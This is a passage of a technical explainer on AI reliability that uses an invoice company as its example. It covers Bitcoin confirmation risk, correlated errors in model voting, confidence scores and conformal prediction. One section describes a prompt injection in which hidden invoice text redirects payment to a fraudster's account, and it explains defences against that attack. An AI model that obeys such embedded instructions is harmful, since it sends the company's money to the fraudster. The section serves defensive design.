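The merchant, however, can't see how many blocks the attacker has already mined in secret. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Nakamoto, allowed for this in *Bitcoin* (2008) by taking each number of blocks the attacker might have found during the wait, multiplying its probability by the chance of catching up from there, and adding the results. The calculation assumes that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. Rosenfeld removed this simplification in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending* (2012), since the attacker has more time when the honest miners are slower than average. The table shows how often the attack succeeds according to each formula.

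| Blocks | Attacker with 10%, Nakamoto | Attacker with 10%, Rosenfeld | Attacker with 30%, Nakamoto | Attacker with 30%, Rosenfeld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20% | 62.8% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.18% | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

In his formula, Nakamoto counts only the blocks added after the one that holds the payment, while Rosenfeld includes that block in his but assumes that the attacker starts with one block already mined. For a payment with a confirmation depth of 6, the relevant figures are therefore Nakamoto's for 5 blocks and Rosenfeld's for 6.

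Many merchants wait for six confirmations. Rosenfeld traces the custom to two arbitrary choices, which were to assume an attacker has at most 10% of the computing power and to accept a 0.1% risk. Against an attacker with 30%, Nakamoto's formula requires 24 blocks after the one containing the payment to bring the risk below 0.1%, and if the attacker has more than half, no number of blocks is enough. The attacker's share may also change. The Nakamoto Institute's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* describes how a group with around 30% can make mining less profitable for everyone else, which might drive other miners to join it.

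Leaving out the attacker's hidden blocks greatly understates the chance that an attack succeeds. Buterin (2016), in *On Settlement Finality*, applies the simple formula to an attacker with 25% of the mining power who is six blocks behind, and gets (1/3)^6, or 0.14%. Rosenfeld's figures for six confirmations are 40 to 60 times higher, at 5.7% for an attacker with 24% and 8.2% for one with 26%. They are higher because the attacker mines throughout the wait and is usually fewer than six blocks behind when it ends. A program that counts a model's votes doesn't have this problem, because it can see the votes for every answer.

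The risk never reaches zero. Bitcoin therefore offers only probabilistic finality, which means that a reversal becomes less and less likely but remains possible. (Banks and clearing houses rely instead on laws that determine when a payment is final.)

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison is useful for random errors. A lead of a given number of votes or blocks gives the same protection however long it took to build, and each vote or block added to the lead reduces the risk by about the same factor. Both methods fail when the wrong side is stronger, which happens in voting if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and in Bitcoin if an attacker has more computing power than the honest miners.

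But blocks are better evidence than repeated answers. A miner's chance of solving the puzzle on each attempt doesn't depend on earlier attempts, and an attacker with 10% of the computing power has the same 10% chance at every block, for every payment. A language model's error rate differs from one invoice to the next, and another run on the same scan gives the company no new information about what is on the page. In the extreme case, where the model always gives the same answer, as Qwen3-235B did a thousand times after Thinking Machines had removed the variation between runs, a lead of a thousand votes is no stronger evidence than a single vote.

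To get something closer to a new block, the company has to change the evidence, for example by scanning the page again or asking the supplier for an electronic copy. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each run, so that an unlucky phrasing doesn't cause the same mistake every time. This can help, but it can't restore a digit that is missing from the scan.

The two methods also answer different questions. Each computer in the Bitcoin network checks for itself that the payer signed the payment and hasn't already spent the money, so a payment's validity isn't decided by vote. Nakamoto points out that an attacker who wins the race between chains therefore can't create money or take someone else's, and can only take back a payment they made. The race decides which of two conflicting payments counts, and Rosenfeld observes that for this purpose it hardly matters which one wins,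 as long as everyone knows that the choice is final. The network's agreement makes the payment count, whereas an invoice total of $748 is still $748 even if a model answers $784 most of the time.

Confirmations therefore make a payment harder to reverse, but they don't show that it went to the right person. If the company paid its suppliers in Bitcoin and the model copied another supplier's address, the payment would receive confirmations like any other, and each one would make the mistake harder to undo. The company has to compare the address with its own records before it pays.

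Bitcoin's security also depends on incentives. An attacker who fails loses the rewards for the blocks in the secret chain, so honest mining is usually more profitable. Decentralized Thoughts argues that confidence in a payment depends on more than accumulated evidence, because attackers respond to how long merchants wait. Reversing a payment after a few months would also need the consent of Bitcoin's users, who would probably reject a chain that rewrote so much history. None of this applies to misreading an invoice, which is equally likely however many votes the company requires.

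Bitcoin's history shows that its formulas don't cover every risk. Buterin lists three times up to 2016 when the network reversed payments after a long time, and none of them involved an attacker winning the race between chains. In 2010 someone exploited a software bug to create more than 180 billion bitcoins, and fixing it meant undoing half a day of payments. In 2013 two versions of the software accepted different blocks as valid, and the split lasted six hours. In 2015 a group of miners built on invalid blocks without checking them, and the network threw out about six blocks.

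In the first case, every computer ran code with the same bug, so their agreement did not protect against it. Buterin advises anyone handling large sums to run several independently written versions of the software and to accept a payment only if all of them do. The invoice company could likewise take votes from different models, which helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

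## Finding out whether repeated answers share the same mistake

Suppose every question in a task has two possible answers. A model is right 99% of the time on 95% of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 5%, so a single run is right 95.6% of the time on average. An engineer who knows only this average might treat all questions alike and use the formula for a lead of k votes to predict the error rate.

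| Lead required | Predicted error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2 in ten million | 4.9% |
| 10 | 5 in 100 trillion | 5.0% |

Voting removes almost every error on the easy questions but adds errors on the hard ones, as it did with the hard invoices, so requiring a lead of 5 votes makes the system slightly less accurate than a single run.

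In this example, the hard questions at least produce some close votes. If the model got them wrong 99% of the time, the votes would look just like those on easy questions. A mistake that several runs or models have in common is a shared error, and more votes can't remove it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides between the outputs. The method relies on the programs failing independently.

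Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Working alone, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests.

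About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracies. The original paper covered only one problem and concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

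Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

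(mean of θ)² + (variance of θ).

Independence would give only the first term, so it holds only if every input is equally hard. The same formula applies to repeated runs of a model. In the opening example, two runs are both wrong on 2.5% of the questions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent.

As the number of programs grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all programs would fail, which is 5% in the opening example. Eckhardt and Lee also considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion. With a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it took seventeen. In another of their examples, the vote was most reliable with seven programs, and adding more made it worse.

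*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Even among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, more than half failed on exactly the same tests.

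Voting still helped: single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because two of their three programs made the same mistake.

### What nine votes are worth

Statisticians have a formula for the value of correlated votes. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let φ be the average correlation between the scores of two voters. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With k voters, the variance of the share of wrong votes is proportional to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. With n independent voters, it would be proportional to 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

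n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

However many voters there are, this number can't exceed 1/φ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five of the models were already worth 1.96 votes on average.

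Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the models had made errors at the same rates but independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Best single model | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
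| Better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Even unanimous votes were much less reliable than independence would suggest. In the main test, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine independent voters who all agreed would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Giving more accurate models more weight, or combining votes in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and the simulated majority in any of the four tasks. This excludes one method whose results were unstable.

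Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the most common human answer isn't always the only reasonable one. Ambiguity doesn't explain the result, though, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are worth four to six votes, depending on the dataset. The figure of about two votes may not apply elsewhere, because the models are no longer the newest and all four tasks involve choosing from a short list of answers.

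### How similar the mistakes of different models are

Larger studies also find that models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

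Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of them, at least one model was right. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, which was below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%, but above the average model, at about 75%. The panel included some weak models, but if 15 voters with that average accuracy had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

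Some of the hardest questions show where shared errors come from. A few depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling issued after their training. The models also tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above".

Averaging repeated runs of one model cancels the random part of its error but leaves the part that other models are likely to share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates many times. On any one question, a model's runs varied independently around its average answer. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

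Letting a model reason before it answers has two opposing effects on how well voting removes errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same two models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that fewer than half the runs got right, from 37% to 14%. Overall, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and on the mathematics problems voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

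Voting can make answers worse when the questions are hard enough. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on more than half of the problems in a difficult science benchmark.

### Measuring shared errors on one's own task

A company can measure φ on its own work. It needs a set of items with known answers, and it has to run every model on all of them and record which answers are wrong. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and are both wrong on a share j of the items, the correlation between their errors is

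φ = (j − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Kohli found that the effective number of votes was stable with about 200 items or more. But those models were wrong about a third of the time, so 200 items contained about 65 errors per model. A model that gets 2% of invoices wrong makes only four errors in 200. To find 65 errors, the invoice company would need to check 3,250 invoices, which would take a clerk about 108 hours. In that set, two such models would both be wrong on about one invoice if they erred independently. If they were both wrong on 26 invoices, φ would be 0.39, as in Kohli's main test.

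The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often a vote will be wrong. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose two groups of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Number of questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |
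| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three right | 60 | 70 |

If the errors are spread evenly, every model in both groups is wrong on 20 questions, and every pair within a group is wrong together on 10. So the correlations are the same, and each group is worth 1.7 votes. But a majority vote is wrong on 10 questions in group A and on 30 in group B, even though on every question at least one model in group B is right.

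The company should therefore directly count how often the vote is wrong, how often unanimous answers are wrong, and how often every model is wrong. Chen points out that this last rate limits the accuracy of any system that returns one of the models' answers, whether it votes or picks the most suitable model for each question. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1%.

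No labelled set of practical size can show that errors in repeated answers are independent when error rates are very low. Butler and Finelli made the same argument about separately written programs.

A company can prove that some shared errors exist even if nobody has labelled the items. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". They ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one, even if nobody knows which it is. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the method proves a shared error rate of at least 6%.

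In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the test can't prove a shared error. If both reject it, their answers look exactly like correct ones. The method therefore gives only a lower limit, which falls toward zero for models that rarely contradict themselves. This means a low result is not evidence of safety, although a high one is a warning. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and the method could prove only 2% to 11%.

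### What makes errors less alike

Changing the prompt or temperature for the whole panel does little to make its votes more independent. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the options and raised the temperature, and the nine models were still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. All nine received the same change each time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if each vote uses a different wording.

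Using models from different developers helps only slightly. Kohli's most similar pair was a Claude and a Gemini model, and choosing the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Gorbett and colleagues found, with one of their methods, that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors (φ) from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it didn't fall. Accuracy often matters more. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and φ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving φ at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

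A company can also choose models that write differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. When panels of five models chosen to differ on this measure decided by majority vote, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. Differences in the meaning of the responses gave no such benefit once the study accounted for this measure. The gain is modest, but it was measured across several benchmarks, and selecting the models requires no labelled answers.

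The theoretical case for using different methods is stronger. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed in different ways, and shows that using different development methods makes joint failures less likely. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Lookahead's success in Checkers Jumping offers some practical support, since the model also approached hard steps from an earlier position. For invoices, a conventional text-recognition program might misread different scans than a language model does, but the company would have to measure this.

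Different sources can correct errors that come from missing or illegible information. Manrique and colleagues call authoritative legal sources a promising way to make answers more reliable, but didn't test them because all their models worked from memory. An electronic copy of a faded invoice avoids the problems of the scan, but still contains any mistake the supplier made.

The best-supported option is to use a different kind of check. For example, checking that the amounts on an invoice add up to its total catches a single misread amount, even if every model misreads it the same way.

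### When someone wants the model to be wrong

The errors so far have been accidental, but a fraudster can also cause them on purpose, for example by adding pale text to an invoice with instructions to use a different bank account. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model processes. The model reads the same invoice in every run, so the attack can cause the same error in all of them.

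If the hidden instruction works on 40% of runs, requiring a lead of 3 reduces the fraudster's chance of success to 23%. If it works on 60% of runs, the same requirement raises the chance to 77%. A fraudster with access to the same model can test many wordings in advance and send only one that usually works. An error rate measured on ordinary invoices therefore gives no upper bound on how often an attack will succeed.

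Using several models makes fraud harder but not impossible. Researchers have known for more than a decade that inputs designed to mislead one model often mislead others, though how often varies widely. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that panels of models have made AI judges more resistant to prompt injection. It also proves that a majority vote withstands every change to an input within set limits if more than half of the models each withstand every such change. But that condition is hard to establish for language models, because an attacker can word an instruction in countless ways. The paper's other result, that larger panels become ever more accurate, assumes that the models' errors are independent, and an attacker will look for an input that misleads the whole panel.

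The invoice company is better protected if it checks payments against information that the fraudster can't change. A program can compare the account on each payment with the one in the supplier's file, which the AI system must not be able to edit. If an invoice gives a new account, a clerk can call the supplier at the number on file, not the one on the invoice.

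## Releasing only the outputs that clear a confidence threshold

A company can also accept that some of its system's outputs will be wrong and try to withhold those. Engineers call this abstention. The invoice company would pay the invoices for which its system's confidence seems high and give the rest to a clerk. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for weighing the harm of errors against the harm of refusing to answer.

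### What it costs to withhold outputs

Suppose a clerk spends two minutes on a payment, which costs the company $1, and always gets it right. A wrong payment costs $400 on average, so withholding a payment saves money if its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 400. The company doesn't know this chance for each payment. It only has a confidence score, which should be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones, and has to choose a threshold below which it withholds payments. The table shows how this might work out on a day with 10,000 payments and no other checks.

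| Payments released | Wrong payments released | Cost of clerks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 9,500 | 60 | $500 | $24,000 | $24,500 |
| 9,000 | 20 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| 8,000 | 6 | $2,000 | $2,400 | $4,400 |
| 5,000 | 3 | $5,000 | $1,200 | $6,200 |
| 0 | 0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Of these options, releasing 8,000 payments is the cheapest. Withholding another 3,000 would catch only three more errors, or one in 1,000.

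Researchers call the share of outputs released the coverage, and the share of released outputs that are wrong the selective risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two into a measure of usefulness, coverage × (1 − risk − τ), where τ is the accuracy above which releasing outputs becomes worthwhile. For the invoice company, τ is 99.75%. Releasing 9,500 payments with 60 errors gives an accuracy of only about 99.4%, so the company would do better to have clerks handle everything.

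Accuracy on the released outputs can't be the only measure, because a system could reach 100% by releasing just one easy output. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of outputs released. It is also useful to compare a method with withholding outputs at random, which on average leaves the error rate of the released outputs unchanged. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, withholding the less confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts cut its error rate from 13.6% to 4.4%. For the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 46.4% to 33.2%.

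### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest score is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. This probability shrinks with every token, so engineers usually average it over the length of the answer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the score also combines uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. If a model assigns a 50% probability each to "$748" and "748 dollars", either answer appears uncertain, although the total they both state has a probability of 100%.

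Engineers can also ask the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities customers can't see.

A third method runs the model several times and measures how far the answers agree in meaning. A second model can group the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. For ten answers, it is 0 if all agree, 0.33 if nine agree, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The entropy is also 0 if the model misreads a scan the same way every time.

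Finally, engineers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the model as it works to predict whether its answer will be right.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

The usual measure of a confidence score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. A score can have a high AUROC even if its values are inaccurate as probabilities. If a model's confidence is 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong, it is overconfident, but a threshold of 97% withholds every wrong answer. A model that is right 98% of the time and always has a confidence of 98% is perfectly calibrated, but its score is no help in deciding which outputs to withhold.

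*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. It measured the models' stated confidence, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and the simple average of the two.

| Score | Runs | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
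| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two runs using both signals did better than eight runs using either signal alone. Results varied widely by subject. In law, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.574.

In other comparisons, scores based on agreement among several answers did best. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scores on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two agreement scores did best overall, though the ranking depended on the task. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that process images as well as text, such as those a company might use to read scanned invoices. It found that agreement in meaning best separated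 right answers from wrong ones, and that stated confidence was close to chance.

How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also varies a great deal between models. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. When the researchers had it judge in a second step whether its answer was true, its AUROC fell to 0.507, which is about chance. In a small medical test, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.644 for GPT-5 nano to 0.919 for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 made no errors in its 135 trials, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

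ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a certain place on a certain day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester with internet access, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

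*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on a task closer to office work, answering questions from a folder of mostly irrelevant financial documents. Its figures for two of the models imply that a confidence threshold of 90 would have withheld only 5 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers and released 22 wrong ones, lowering the error rate from 21% to 19%. For Claude Fable 5, the same threshold would have withheld 37 of 118 answers and lowered the rate from 19% to 11%. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. The test had only 41 different questions, however, and Sánchez later found that the grading program had marked some correct answers as wrong. Under provisional corrected grading, the 72% falls to about 50%.

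The evidence on probes is divided. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to read a model's internal state before it wrote anything. The probes predicted whether answers would be correct better than the models' stated confidence did, even on other kinds of factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested, and that they work better after the model has answered. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not.

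No confidence score is best in every case, and a poor choice can leave very few answers to release. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Qwen-7B answered a set of science questions. With average token probability as the score, it could release only 0.9% of its answers at an error rate of 10%. When it judged its own answers, it could release 46.3%. On another set of questions, total token probability did better than self-judgement. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it, and most benchmarks use only one wording. The invoice company therefore has to compare scores on its own invoices.

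### Setting the threshold by split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, a method that statisticians developed in the early 2000s, sets a threshold from labelled examples and works with any score. Suppose the company wants at most 1% of payments to be both wrong and released, so α = 0.01. It proceeds as follows:

1. Clerks work out the right payments for n = 2,000 invoices that the company hasn't used for anything else. This is the calibration set. The system gets 40 of them wrong.
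2. The company records, for each example, the threshold that would have kept a wrong payment from going out. This number is 0 if the payment is correct. If the payment is wrong, it is the system's confidence.
3. It sorts these numbers and takes the one ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 2,001 × 0.99 = 1,980.99, so it takes the 1,981st smallest.
4. It uses that number as the threshold, and releases a new payment only if the system's confidence is higher.

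The 1,960 correct payments come first in the sorted list, all with 0, so the 1,981st number is the 21st lowest confidence among the 40 errors. The remaining 19 errors had higher confidence, so the threshold would have released them. That is 0.95% of the 2,000 payments.

The proof that this also works for new payments assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new payment and the 2,000 examples are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new payment has a number like those in step 2, although nobody knows it yet. If we sorted all 2,001 numbers and broke ties at random, the new payment's number would be equally likely to be in any position. The probability that it is among the lowest 1,981 is 1,981/2,001, or just over 99%. In that case, its number is no higher than the threshold, so the company withholds the payment if it is wrong. The chance that a payment is both wrong and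 released is therefore at most 1%.

The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model is or how good the confidence score is. If the score were a random number, the guarantee would still hold, but the company would have to withhold about half of all payments to bring a 2% error rate down to 1%. A better score lets the company release more payments.

Stricter targets need more examples. To limit wrong payments to one in 10,000, the company needs at least 9,999 examples. With exactly that many, the threshold is the confidence of the most confident error in the set. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of examples, so no threshold is safe and the company has to withhold everything.

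### Removing doubtful claims from a text

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a false claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts the method to remove such claims and keep the rest. GPT-4 splits an answer into separate claims, and the system scores each claim by how many of five further answers to the same question contain it. For each labelled answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. They choose one of these thresholds by rank, as in step 3, and the system applies it to new answers. GPT-4 then joins the remaining claims into a text. If an answer says that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th US president and was born in Idaho, the system should remove the birthplace.

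In the researchers' tests on short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps raised the share by about 15 percentage points. In another experiment, they set the threshold 1,000 times, each time using a different random draw of 25 labelled answers, and the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee holds only on average over such draws, so a company with an unlucky calibration set can set its threshold too low.

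Stricter targets remove far more text. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied the method with two models to three sets of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents.

| Target | Answers with every claim supported | Claims kept | Answers with any text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56–76% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 89–91% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
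| 95% | 96–97% | 4–31% | 10–51% |

The method met its targets or came within about a percentage point of them, but at the 95% target it left about 50% to 90% of the answers empty, depending on the model and the questions.

Several later methods try to keep more or better text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the steps left after filtering to fit together, because a true step in a chain of reasoning makes no sense if the filter has removed the steps before it. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt. The choice of score matters here too, but a good score need not take much computation. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a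 claim did as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Three promises that sound alike

An empty answer contains no false claims, so Mohri and Hashimoto count it as correct. Suppose a 95% target leaves only ten answers in 100 with any text. Five of the 100 may be wrong, and all five would be among those ten, so half of the answers that users read could be wrong. The guarantee still holds because it covers all 100 answers, but users may have expected it to cover just the ones they read. The table shows what three similar guarantees mean for the invoice company at a level of 1%.

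| Promise | What it allows | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Few payments are both wrong and released | 100 wrong payments for every 10,000 invoices, even if the company releases only 200 payments | Split conformal prediction |
| Few released payments are wrong | 2 wrong payments if the company releases 200 | An upper bound on the error rate among released payments |
| This payment is unlikely to be wrong | A 1% chance of error for each payment, whatever the invoice | Not possible from examples alone |

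Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to limit the share of released outputs that are wrong. In their tests, a language model judges which of two texts people would prefer, and a verdict is wrong if it differs from the human choice. Starting with a very strict threshold, they count how many verdicts it would release on the calibration set and how many of those are wrong. From these counts they calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, in the same way as the rule of three. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the target. The user chooses how often the method may fail because of an unlucky calibration set, for example 10% of the time.

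If a model isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger and more expensive model with its own threshold. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, then used GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4. If GPT-4 wasn't confident enough either, the system gave no verdict. To measure confidence, they had each model imitate several human annotators and checked how far the imitations agreed. For GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the model's stated confidence.

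They repeated one experiment, on summaries, 1,000 times with different sets of 500 labelled examples. The target was 90% agreement with people.

| Method | Verdicts released | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, releasing every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence score at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold that just met the target on the examples | 57.7% | 47.5% |
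| Three models, with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold that just meets the target on the examples misses it about half the time on new cases, so the safety margin in the upper bound is necessary. Here the margin reduced coverage by only two points, though the last method also used more models. In a separate test, human annotators agreed with one another less often on the cases the system withheld (81.5%) than on those it released (90.2%), so the system was withholding cases that people also found hard to judge.

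The models in these tests are now old, but the statistics apply to any model and any score. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for question answering. The bound needs more data than split conformal prediction does. For a target of one in 10,000, the rule of three requires 30,000 released payments without an error, while split conformal prediction requires the 9,999 examples mentioned above.

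### Why examples can't give a guarantee for each input

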